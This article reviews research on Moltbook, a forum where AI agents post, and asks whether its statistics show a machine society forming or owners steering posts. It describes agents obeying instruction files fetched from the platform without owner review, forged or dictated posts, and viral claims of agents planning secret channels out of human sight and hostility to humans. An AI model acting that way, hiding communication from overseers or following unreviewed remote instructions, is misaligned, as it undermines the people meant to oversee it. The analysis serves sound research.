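# What statistics from AI agent forums can show about machine society and alignment

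## What an agent forum is and what its records contain

An agent forum is a discussion site where AI agents write the posts and people observe. An agent is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text) combined with software that lets it act on its own schedule. The best-known agent forum is Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on January 28, 2026. It is laid out like Reddit. Agents post in topical communities called submolts, comment in nested threads, and vote posts and comments up or down.

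The posts are public, and researchers have downloaded millions of them into collections, or corpora, that also include comments and account records. Readers have treated statistics from these corpora as evidence about whether machines left to talk to one another form a society, and whether they stay aligned, meaning they keep pursuing what their developers and users intend. How strong that evidence is depends on how the posts were produced and how much of that process was recorded.

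### Moltbook from launch to the Meta purchase

Schlicht has said that he wrote none of the site's code and had his AI assistant, Clawd Clawderberg, build it. The assistant then took over much of the site's day-to-day management. In Mediafax's *Moltbook*, a Romanian article that relays an NBC News report, Schlicht says the bot welcomes newcomers, makes announcements and deletes spam without him.

The number of agents registered on Moltbook more than quadrupled in a day. The homepage showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts on January 30, when Willison (2026) described the site in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. A day later the newsletter mjtdev noted 149,248 agents and 13,292 posts, so at least nine in ten registered accounts had no posts. Registering was also easy. The security researcher Gal Nagli claimed to have created 500,000 accounts with a single agent,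 according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, an early Russian article on the forum.

The first headlines were about Crustafarianism, a religion that venerated lobsters and soon had a website, five tenets and 64 "prophets". One user said that his agent had devised the faith while he slept. According to Afisha Daily, two of the tenets are that the heartbeat is prayer and that context is consciousness. "Heartbeat" and "context" are both terms from the software the agents run on. *48 Hours of Moltbook* (2026), an unsigned report in The AI Times, credits a manifesto by an account named Shellraiser with 316,000 upvotes. That is more than twice the number of agents registered that day, so if the figure is right, it cannot represent one vote per agent.

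TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* recounts that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, at first found the site astonishing but soon called it "a dumpster fire". Fortune (2026) compared the excitement with a scare in 2017. Facebook had adjusted an experiment because its researchers wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people, but many reports suggested that it had shut the experiment down because the bots had invented their own language.

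Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on March 10, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. Meta did not disclose the price. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, it praised the idea of an "always-on directory" of agents more than the agents' posts. By then Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, and in June it reported 2,895,874, of which 206,839 had a human-verified owner. The forum appears to have continued under Meta, since Charles and Gherman (2026) still wrote about it in the present tense in November, in *Quand les réseaux sociaux n’ont même plus besoin de nous*.

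### How one post comes about

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free program by the developer Peter Steinberger. It runs continuously on a person's computer and connects a language model to messaging apps and other tools. The person who sets up an agent is its owner, and first influences it by choosing the model.

An OpenClaw agent also has personality files. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace* lists SOUL.md for persona, tone and boundaries, AGENTS.md for operating instructions, and USER.md for who the owner is. All are plain text that the owner can edit. OpenClaw inserts them into the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before any message, so the agent does not decide whether to read them. The agent can also rewrite the files, as Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out, so even a complete copy of a SOUL.md would not show which sentences the owner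 wrote.

To have an agent join the forum, its owner sends it a link to skill.md, an instruction file on Moltbook's server. (An instruction file is any text file, from the platform or the owner, with directions for the agent to follow when it wakes.) The agent downloads the file, registers an account and receives a key for the API, the interface through which programs send requests to the site. It also receives a claim link for its owner, who posts a verification message on X. In the copy of the skill on ClawHub, a public library of OpenClaw add-ons, the next step is for the agent to add a recurring Moltbook visit to its own checklist, HEARTBEAT.md.

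From here a timer, called the heartbeat, drives the agent. Some accounts of Moltbook give its interval as thirty minutes and others as four hours, because waking the agent and visiting the forum have separate intervals. OpenClaw wakes the agent every thirty minutes by default, or every hour under some Anthropic logins, according to the April 2026 version of its documentation. The Moltbook line in HEARTBEAT.md sets how often the agent visits the forum. On January 30, the wording Willison copied from skill.md called for a visit if at least four hours had passed since the last one. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compares archived copies of the platform's files and dates the change to thirty minutes to February 5. Before then, an agent on default settings woke about eight times for every visit to the forum. Agents that had already copied the old line may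 have kept it for some time after the change.

The owner can change the timer's interval, restrict it to certain hours, replace its prompt, or trigger a heartbeat by hand. The owner can also message the agent and ask for a post, but doesn't have to do any of this. A safety notice in ClawHub's *Molt Skills* warns that the agent could keep posting publicly "without the user reviewing each action", and a good part of the forum's text may well have reached the site before any person read it.

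When a visit is due, the agent fetches a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows it, so the platform influences what the agent writes. Glama's *Moltbook*, a third-party summary from early February, gives the checklist at the time: check for a new version of the skill once a day, check private messages, check the feed, consider posting if a day has passed since the last post, then explore, upvote and comment. Moltbook's instructions also include encouragement, such as "be the friend who shows up". The platform changed its files several times in the first weeks, adding limits on new accounts and later redesigning the checklist, and these changes measurably affected what agents did.

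The agent then reads the feed. Apart from private messages, the feed is the main way for one agent's words to reach another on the site, and the platform's software determines what appears in it. Sources disagree about whether agents remember anything afterwards. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, say they have memory. The documentation suggests that this depends on the owner's settings. By default, OpenClaw runs each heartbeat inside the agent's main conversation, with its history attached, but an owner can save money by having each heartbeat start without that history. OpenClaw also loads a long-term memory file if one exists.

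Because the heartbeat runs in the main conversation, the owner's ordinary requests are also in the model's context when it writes for the forum, and they can influence a post that the owner never asked for. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent that commented in Indonesian and whose profile said it worked for an Indonesian speaker, who had it remind his family to pray. Willison quotes another agent, which posted a setup guide and reported that its owner had given it control of his Android phone that evening.

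The model now composes the text, and its training shapes the phrasing, choice of subject and tone. The agent then sends the text to the API with its key and the name of a community, which is "general" in every posting example that Zerhoudi and colleagues found in the archived files. Since late February, the agent has also had to solve a small mathematical puzzle before a new post becomes visible. The puzzle is meant to be easy for a language model and slow for a person. The API cannot verify who composed a request, and in the first days an exposed database let outsiders post as any agent, as 404 Media reported in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*.

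### What a scraped record holds

A researcher who collects posts through the public API sees only the result of this process. The corpus of Zerhoudi and colleagues, which covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments up to March 9, has typical contents. The table lists the main fields alongside the corresponding facts that stay on the owner's computer or are never saved.

| | In the record | Not in the record |
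|---|---|---|
| Text | Wording of the post or comment | The model's reasoning; earlier drafts |
| Time | Moment of posting | Whether the timer or the owner set the agent going |
| Account | Name, self-description, karma (a points total), often the owner's X handle | Model and version; personality file; private instructions |
| Place | Community; for a comment, the parent post or comment | Whatever else the agent had read |
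| Votes | Upvotes, downvotes, a score | Whether the voter was following an instruction to vote |
| Platform's marks | Verification status; spam and deletion flags | Whether an agent or a person's script solved the puzzle |

The missing model name makes it harder to study how agents influence each other. Such studies need to know which accounts share a model, since two copies of one model may write alike without ever having interacted. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents name a model in their self-description, and 89% of those name Claude, Anthropic's model. It is unknown whether the other agents have the same mix of models. One account's text may also come from more than one model or version, because OpenClaw lets owners assign a cheaper model to heartbeats than to their own conversations with the agent.

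The records also leave out the agents' reasoning. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps might show whether an agent was following its owner's wishes, the checklist or another agent's argument. OpenClaw doesn't send them even to the owner unless the owner turns that option on. The records also show little of what an agent read before it wrote. An agent that comments has probably read the parent of its comment, but a new post has no parent, so nothing in the record links it to anything the agent read.

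The platform's own instructions are an exception because they are public and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saved copies of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 41 copies from between January 30 and March 5. An outsider can therefore date a change in those files and look for its effects in the posts. No comparable archive exists for the owners' files, which is why attribution, or deciding whether a post came from the agent's own run or from an owner's direction, is so much harder. Each corpus also contains only part of the forum's posts or comments, and that share is called its coverage.

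### Three readings and the word "emergence"

People who have looked at this material disagree about what it is. Some think agents that read and answer one another are producing the collective patterns of a society, with nobody in charge of the result. Others think owners controlled the posts that matter, using personality files, prompts or their own typing to get the text they wanted. Still others think the forum is mass-produced model output, the text that similar models will write whenever a timer triggers the same checklist.

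In a single corpus, an owner may dictate a manifesto, forty agents on timers may praise it in nearly the same words, and one agent may take up an idea from the thread and use it for a week. The records of all three have the same fields. Evidence that some posts were staged therefore does not show how the others were produced, and a statistic computed over the whole corpus combines all three kinds of activity.

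Much of the argument depends on "emergence", which the studies use in more than one sense. Li and colleagues take their definition from computational social science, where emergent patterns are those that arise over time from repeated interaction. Under this definition the interaction causes the pattern, so the pattern should disappear without it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) uses "emergent collective dynamics" for patterns that resemble those in human communities. Across more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments, activity is heavy-tailed (a few accounts produce a great deal, most very little), popularity follows a power law, and attention to a post fades with time. The relation between upvotes and the size of a discussion, however, differs from the human pattern.

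Statistics from an agent forum can resemble those from a human forum even if the agents don't influence one another. Suppose that a few owners set their agents to run every few minutes and most owners lost interest within days. Activity would be heavy-tailed even if no agent had ever read another's post. Reciprocity is the share of directed links between accounts that run both ways, though studies define the links differently. It can also arise by accident, because two agents that comment on everything in their feeds will sometimes answer each other. Interpreting either statistic therefore requires a baseline, the value it would take if the agents had no influence on one another.

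Other authors use "emergence" to mean that no person intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues summarise one such study, by Lin and co-authors, which found thematic communities forming "without human intervention". That would rule out the owner as the cause of a community, but the platform's checklist could still have caused it.

Li and colleagues define "AI socialization" more strictly, which makes their definition more useful. It requires that an agent's observable behaviour adapt because of sustained interaction, beyond any change due to the agent's own drift or an outside cause. An owner rewriting a personality file halfway through the study would be an outside cause. But Li and colleagues assume there are no human users in the loop, and the record has no field that would show such an edit.

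## The case that the records show a society of agents forming

Researchers who see a society forming on Moltbook point to order that nobody planned. Thousands of owners set up agents separately, with different instructions and models, and no one gave the agents roles. But the agents' activity settled into stable patterns, several of which also occur on human forums. Agents founded communities with recognisable themes and warned one another about risky advice. These communities and warnings could be early forms of institutions and norms.

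### Patterns shared with human forums

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia provide the broadest evidence. Their October 2026 revision covers the forum's first eight months and the 184,909 agents that posted or commented in that time. They consider it implausible that people directed so many messages one by one. Some patterns also persisted after the launch. The number of weekly active agents fell from about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that, but the monthly distribution of how long posts kept receiving comments changed little from February to August.

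Their methods come from earlier research on Reddit and Twitter, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| Exponent | Moltbook | Human forums |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post (tail) | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 (Reddit) |
| Subscribers per community (tail) | 2.40 | about 1.86 (Reddit) |
| Upvotes against number of comments | 0.79 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Direct replies against number of comments | 1.03 | about 1 (Reddit) |
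| Growth in comments against age of post | −1.23 | about −1 (Twitter) |

The first two rows describe heavy tails. If the number of posts with x comments is proportional to x^(−α), the distribution is a power law, and a smaller α means giant discussions are more common. The fit for comments uses only posts with at least 100 comments. A pure power law described that tail well in the first weeks after launch, but a lognormal distribution, which falls off faster at the extreme, fits the full eight months better.

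De Marzo, Marin and Garcia grouped posts by number of comments and averaged the upvotes in each group. Upvotes rose with comments by an exponent of 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments had about six times as many upvotes. On Reddit, it would have about ten times as many. They tested four explanations: hidden downvotes, the author's standing, votes that stop arriving before comments do, and arguments that attract replies without approval. The effect remained in every test, and they leave its cause open. They did not test the influence of the platform's checklist, which included an instruction to upvote as part of a visit, so agents may have voted regardless of their interest in a discussion.

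The last row is meant to capture fading attention. For each half-hour of a post's life, they calculated the fraction by which its total number of comments grew, then averaged over posts. This fraction shrinks even if attention stays constant, because the same number of new comments is a smaller share of a larger total. A post that gets exactly ten comments every half-hour grows by 100%, then 50%, then 33%. That steady rate gives an exponent of −1, the value reported for Twitter. The steeper Moltbook figure implies that comments slow down. More directly, posts they followed for three days had, on average, 98.3% of their comments within the first day. But a feed that favours new posts would cause the same slowdown even if the agents had no sense of novelty.

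The shape of the discussions also shows how a match with human data can mislead. On Moltbook, as on Reddit and Twitter, threads that are wide for their size tend to be shallow for their size. Branching conversation is one process that produces this relation, and it makes both depth and width grow with the square root of the number of comments. But De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that Moltbook discussions hardly deepen as they grow, and the additional comments collect near the top instead.

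All of these figures describe the forum after cleaning. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia excluded 33,578 posts that a few accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. Those posts were 0.8% of the total but held about half of the stored comments. The cleaning is reasonable, but the human-like patterns come only from the comments that remained after the most obviously automated half was removed.

### Why heavy tails are weak evidence

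A short calculation shows that a heavy tail can arise without agents reading, understanding or preferring anything. Suppose events on a forum arrive one at a time. Each event is a new post with probability c, and otherwise a comment on an existing post. The probability that a comment lands on a given post is proportional to that post's size s, which counts the post itself and its comments so far.

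After t events, the sizes of all posts add up to t. A post of size s therefore grows at an average rate of

ds/dt = (1 − c) · s / t

and a post that appeared at event t₀ has an expected size of (t/t₀)^(1−c). Posts larger than s are the ones that appeared before event t · s^(−1/(1−c)). Since new posts arrive evenly, these early posts make up a share s^(−1/(1−c)) of the total. This is a power law with

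α = 1 + 1/(1 − c).

About 4.16 million posts and 9.6 million comments remain in the corpus after the spam filter, so c is about 0.30 and the model gives an α of 2.4. With the spam included, c is about 0.18 and α is 2.2. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia measured 2.22. The model therefore shows that a tail of roughly the observed steepness can arise without social understanding. The close match doesn't prove that Moltbook works this way, and the model doesn't reproduce the faster fall-off that they found at the extreme end of the tail.

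In the model, earlier posts also grow larger simply because they appeared earlier. With c at 0.30, after a million events a post that appeared at event 100 has an expected size of about 630, and one that appeared at event 10,000 has about 25. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for early accounts in Moltbook's first twelve days, which they called a "rich get richer" type of behaviour. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has nearly everything. It was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. They interpret this as consistent with a rapidly forming hierarchy, but note that they had not corrected for the longer time early accounts had to collect votes. A feed that ranks posts by score could produce such a hierarchy by itself, since posts with votes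 would be easier to find and so get more votes.

Copying can produce the same kind of heavy tail among real AI agents. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents that left notes for one another on a small public wiki during a timed test. In their model, an agent opens a new page with probability 0.26 and otherwise picks a random entry from the last 100 in the list of recent edits. The model predicts that 2.8% of pages will attract at least 20 accounts, and the observed share was 3.1%. It does not include the quality of pages or the purposes of agents. It also differs from the calculation above, because the wiki agents followed recent edits and paid little attention to how many others had already written on a page. Since both rules produce heavy tails, a heavy tail alone is not enough to identify which rule produced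 it.

This does not count against a society either, because people also copy one another. De Marzo and colleagues note that similar models fit the popularity of baby names, and they regard copying as a form of coordination that takes little effort and helped the wiki agents find useful pages. But they could test for copying because the wiki's records, unlike Moltbook's, show what an agent could see before it wrote. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia attribute the Moltbook patterns to agents that follow majorities and favour popular content, but the tails would look much the same if the ranking software mainly produced them.

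### Communities sorted by theme

The communities on Moltbook, called submolts, are a different kind of evidence because agents chose which ones to create. For *Exploring Silicon-Based Societies* (2026), Lin, Shih and colleagues collected the descriptions of 12,758 submolts within days of the launch. They converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used software to group similar descriptions without specifying themes in advance. The groups covered interests typical of people, reflection on being a machine, and early economic and coordinating activity. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents "systematically organize collective space", and call the study of such structures silicon sociology.

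A community's description records what an agent wrote when it opened the community, and other agents may never have joined. Lin and colleagues report about 13,000 communities and 64,000 posts at the start of February, an average of about five posts per community. In Price and colleagues' sample, 68.6% of the communities with any posts had only one contributor. Zerhoudi and colleagues object that the study never examines whether the communities worked as communities, with coherent topics and sustained interaction.

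The themes also don't require contact between agents. If a thousand agents each open a community without reading the others' descriptions, and their models tend to write about consciousness, software and cryptocurrency, clustering software will still find groups. Lin and colleagues' map of what agents proposed to talk about is useful, but it is weak evidence of whether the agents organised anything together.

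### Warnings and whether anyone answers them

A norm is stronger evidence of a society than a shared theme, because enforcing it involves at least two parties. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for norms in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They labelled a post "action-inducing" if it contained any instructional cue from a list, such as "use", "run", "should" or "how to", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. They then used keywords to sort comments into endorsement, norm enforcement (cautionary comments), toxicity and everything else, and most fell into the last category. Cautionary comments were more common under action-inducing posts than under others, and toxic ones were rare under both. Manik and Wang interpret this as selective social regulation without human oversight.

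The word lists are too crude to support that conclusion. A post counts as action-inducing if it contains a single "should", whether it recommends deleting a database or being kind. A comment counts as norm enforcement if it contains words such as "unsafe" or "risky", which are likely to appear in any discussion of running code. Posts about code also contain more instructions, so a shared topic could explain the difference without any norm. Manik and Wang call the difference significant, but their results section reports no significance test. They also acknowledge that they do not know whether any agent carried out an instruction.

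Even a real warning enforces little if the agent that receives it never responds. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five Moltbook communities with five Reddit communities on similar topics, such as philosophy. The Reddit comments came from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them. The researchers defined a challenge as a reply that disputed an earlier comment, for instance by asking for a source, and a repair as an attempt to resolve the dispute by clarifying, conceding or supplying evidence.

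| Average share | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that get a reply from anyone | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returns | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges that end in a substantive repair by that author, in an exchange of at least two comments | 34.4% | 0.4% |

The Moltbook figure in the last row comes from four of 1,005 cases, as judged by a language model. The keyword method for finding challenges was also less accurate on Moltbook, where 22% of flagged replies were real challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this cuts the gap in replies from about 33 times to about 11 times, which is still large. Agents also rarely returned after uncritical replies, so they were not avoiding criticism in particular.

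Zhang and colleagues counted challenges to comments, while most of the warnings that Manik and Wang counted were probably comments on posts. If 6.4% of comments reply to another comment, as the first row of the table shows, at most about 7% of comments made directly on a post can have received a reply, even if no two replies answered the same one. An agent could still have heeded a warning without replying, or learned from a warning to someone else, and neither study would detect that.

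The missing replies are weaker evidence of what the models can do. Zhang and colleagues gave four language models a challenge and varied whether the model saw its text, received a notification and could take more than one turn. GPT-5.4 wrote something that resembled a repair in 40.9% of cases when it saw the challenge and in 7.8% when it saw no text. When it saw a comment of the same length on the same topic, but without the disagreement, the rate was 7.3%. So the model responds to criticism it sees, but agents on Moltbook may often not see it. According to Glama's summary, the early checklist had no separate step for replies to the agent's own comments. The platform's design probably explains much of the gap but not all of it, because GPT-5.4 still attempted a repair in 2 to 3% of cases with every aid removed, while the same kind of keyword search found no direct repairs on Moltbook.

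### Four conditions for a society

Whether all this amounts to a society depends on what the word requires. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose four conditions and give an example of a system that fails each one:

- Individualized objectives. Each agent pursues its own interests or its user's, even when they conflict with those of other agents or the platform. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that build one piece of software together fail, because all three serve a single goal.
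- Rules and governance. The agents act under shared constraints on what they may do, what they can see and what happens after a violation. Agents that meet at random across the open internet fail.
- Autonomy. The agents do most of the deciding, although a user may set a general goal. Trading programs that execute fixed strategies fail, and Lee and colleagues describe them as a society of the firms that run them.
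- Scale and complexity. A large population interacts in a sustained way and produces patterns that its members' separate behaviour cannot explain. Chatbots that serve billions of people fail, because they have no lasting influence on one another.

Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system meets all four conditions. They consider Moltbook a strong example of scale and complexity, but see limited evidence of autonomy and individualized objectives because the public record omits the owners' prompts and private instructions. Moltbook might meet both of those conditions without anyone being able to show it from the posts.

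Their verdict on scale and complexity seems generous. Moltbook has scale, but their own definition also requires sustained interaction, and authors there almost never return to a disputed comment. In Price and colleagues' sample, the median account's observed activity lasted 2.48 minutes.

### A society unlike a human one

Supporters of this reading can reply that Reddit is the wrong standard. Lin and colleagues reject the premise that a society must consist of "carbon-based actors". They ask how agents divide up social space, not whether their exchanges resemble human conversation. They contrast this approach with a network study by Holtz, which found shallow threads and few mutual links. Lee and colleagues likewise argue that agent societies are more than simulations of human ones. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) suggest one alternative in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*. From 122,438 early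 posts and their comments, they describe a social structure shaped more by technical coordination than by conversation. An agent that posts a fix for a software fault and never returns to the thread may have contributed all it needed to, if other agents use the fix.

This is a fair point about definitions, and it weakens the Reddit comparison as a test of whether a society exists. But if a society of agents need not resemble a human one, then heavy tails and fading attention cannot support the claim that one is forming merely because human forums have them too. The case would then depend on evidence of coordination, such as an agent adopting a fix that it would not have adopted if another agent had not posted it. Manik and Wang counted thousands of posts with instructional language, but they had no data on whether other agents acted on them.

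## The case that owners steered what the agents wrote

One agent following another's advice is evidence of coordination between agents only if no owner wrote the advice or ordered the agent to follow it. Within a week of Moltbook's launch, many observers had concluded that people were behind the posts that made it famous. In *On Moltbook*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's judgement that even the bots' own posts were "more puppetry than autonomy". In the same passage, Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agents for businesses, says that nothing on the site happens "without explicit human direction".

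Greyling's claim is too strong if it means that owners told their agents to write every post, since an agent on default settings visits the forum on a timer. But the puppetry reading depends only on owners having shaped the posts that people cite as signs of a machine society, and there is direct evidence that they shaped some of those posts.

### Who could post, and under whose name

On January 31, the cloud-security company Wiz found a key to Moltbook's whole database in the website's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents per owner. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register accounts and had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Wiz concluded that the network was largely people "operating fleets of bots".

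The ratio is a poor guide to who wrote the posts. The Daily Wire points out that it includes about 500,000 accounts that Gal Nagli, who led the review at Wiz, registered himself. Without them the ratio drops to about 59. The total may also include many accounts that nobody ever claimed, because an agent registers before its owner claims it. Most accounts had not yet posted. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* gives about 124,000 posts for the 1.5 million agents.

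The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same open database independently of Wiz, and 404 Media reported his discovery. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that the database exposed every agent's secret key, which let outsiders post as any agent, and that 404 Media verified the exposure for itself. Wiz could also change existing posts, and proved it by replacing the text of one with a disclosure notice.

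By Wiz's timeline, Moltbook closed this access in the first hour of February 1 (UTC), about four days after the launch. Neither Wiz nor 404 Media reported how many people had used it. The fault is therefore a reason to doubt any single post from those four days, but it does not show that anyone forged a particular one.

An easier method, which the repair did not affect, is for owners to send text straight to the API with their own agent's key, without using a language model. Nagli pointed this out on X, and NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* reports his view that several widely shared conversations did not come from agents acting alone. A Wired reporter found it fairly easy to pose as a bot with help from ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*.

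### Tracing the viral screenshots

Some of the most alarming screenshots showed agents planning to talk where people could not read their messages. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, looked into the three that had spread furthest. He found that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed a post that does not exist. 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI uprising* reproduces the X post in which he reported this.

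Stewart had no obvious reason to play the danger down, since he said in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that AI scheming is real and could become more serious. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review found that a post Karpathy had shared was written by a person posing as a bot.

A commercial link gives an owner a motive, but it doesn't show what the owner did. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* describes Eudaemon_0, one of the forum's best-known agents, which campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and recommended an app its owner had built. The owner may have dictated the posts or asked the agent to promote the app. The two may also have been working on the app together, so that the agent's context was full of it when a timer prompted it to post. Astral Codex Ten interprets the episode more as excessive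 loyalty to the owner than as rebellion, perhaps with some direct control by the owner.

Three screenshots are also a small sample, and Stewart picked them because they were viral. Suppose that owners dictate one post in a hundred, and that a dictated post is a hundred times as likely to spread on X because somebody designed it to spread. Then about half of the posts that spread will be dictated, even though 99% of the forum's posts are not. So Stewart's result is a good reason to distrust famous posts, but it is weak evidence about the posts that nobody shared.

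### Four kinds of steering

"Human involvement" covers several activities that leave the agent very different amounts to decide:

- Dictating a post. The owner supplies the words, and the agent contributes at most its name. The Wired reporter's test shows that this was easy, and the post that Karpathy shared is an actual case.
- Prompting a topic. The owner names a subject or an effect, and the model writes the text. The Daily Dot describes an X user who published screenshots of himself directing his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". If he supplied the wording as well, this was dictation.
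- Writing a personality. The owner sets the agent's character in a standing file and may never ask for a particular post. Astral Codex Ten lists an agent that talks like a pirate and another that plays a rabbi, and assumes that their owners told them to.
- Running many accounts by script. A program registers accounts, or posts, comments and votes from them, in numbers that no person could manage by hand. The implausible vote total for Shellraiser's manifesto probably belongs here. Astral Codex Ten suspects that its owner found a way to manufacture votes, and notes that a cryptocurrency named after the agent soon followed.

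Wiz's count of owners concerns only the last of these. It shows how easily one person could hold many accounts, but not whether those accounts did anything. Stewart's tracing fits equally well whether owners dictated the text or only prompted the topic.

The puppetry and society readings differ least when owners give their agents topic prompts. An agent that starts a religion may be carrying out its owner's order to start one, or it may have been told only to visit Moltbook and enjoy itself, in which case the owner did not specify the religion. Astral Codex Ten searched X for owners' prompts and found only four reports of them, most of which amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". Such prompts leave the subject to the model but encourage strangeness, and they would explain much of the forum's tone even if no owner dictated any posts. But four is a tiny sample, and owners who gave more specific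 orders had less reason to publish them.

Crustafarianism shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether and how an owner steered an agent. Astral Codex Ten doubts the owner's story that it arose while he slept, because most projects on the forum died within hours and this one kept going for days. It guesses that the few lasting projects had direct human guidance, unusual technology or a standing prompt to keep working on the same thing. A standing prompt would also fit the owner's story, because an instruction he gave the day before could have caused the agent to write its scripture while he slept.

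### Li's timing test

O'Reilly told The Verge that the extent of human scripting was close to impossible to measure. Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to measure it in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), collecting 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from the forum's first 14 days. Li argues that owners were behind nearly all the stories that made headlines.

The method uses only the times of posts. An agent that runs on its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals. An owner who tells an agent to post does so when he has a free moment or an idea, which makes the intervals uneven. Li measures unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

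CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

An agent that posts at intervals of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours has a mean interval of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.35 hours. Its coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.1. An agent with intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean but a standard deviation of 5.2 hours, so its CoV is 1.3. Li labels accounts with a CoV below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1.0 human-influenced, and leaves those in between undecided. Li excludes comments because an agent may answer a mention at any time.

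A stable estimate needs at least five posts, and only 9,838 accounts had that many.

| Li's label | CoV | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| Undecided | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | above 1.0 | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The human-influenced majority is a majority only of the accounts that posted often, and makes up fewer than one in ten of all the agents in the corpus. The split also depends on the data used. In an earlier version of the analysis, which covered ten days of posts and required at least three per account, 26.5% of accounts were autonomous and 36.8% were human-influenced. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with substantial AI assistance, reports both sets of results side by side, and warns that errors may remain.

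Li checked whether other signs of steering matched the timing evidence. In the earlier data, 28.5% of the accounts with the most irregular timing belonged to owners with no followers on X, compared with 18.3% of the most regular accounts. The irregular accounts' posts also scored higher for promotion and staged language. In the full data, promotional wording and similar markers had no significant association with timing. Li takes this to mean that timing and content measure different things, and relies mainly on an accident for evidence of steering.

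Li reports that Moltbook went offline on January 31 after the security breach and came back on February 3 with all keys reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. (Li gives the length as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart.) Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of all classified accounts in the earlier data. Li argues that people who prompted their agents by hand noticed the outage and reconnected at once, while agents that ran unattended stayed offline until their owners noticed.

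Li had no posts of known origin to confirm that irregular timing indicates an owner's involvement. Even if it does, it indicates only that the owner told the agent when to post. Timing can't be used to tell whether the owner dictated a manifesto or just asked for something about consciousness. Nor can it be used to detect instructions in personality files. An owner could write "found a religion and recruit for it" into SOUL.md and leave the agent to its timer, and the account could have a CoV of 0.1 and be labeled "autonomous". Li concedes that an operator could also schedule prompts at regular intervals. The 15.3% are therefore accounts with regular timing, and some may have had very detailed instructions.

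### Six themes and their first posters

Li then applied the labels to six themes that had gone viral. For each one, Li searched the corpus for keywords, took the earliest match and looked up the timing of the account that posted it. Li also compared how common each theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | First poster's timing | Share before | Share after | Fall | Li's verdict |
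|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | – | – | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Undecided | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Too few posts | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Too few posts | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

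A theme counted as human-seeded if its first poster had a CoV above 1.0 or if its share fell by more than half. The exception is "my human", the agents' phrase for their owners, which Li attributes to the platform because its instruction file uses the phrase. No theme began with a clearly autonomous account. Li concludes that the talk of consciousness, the religion and the manifestos were probably "human performances staged through AI intermediaries".

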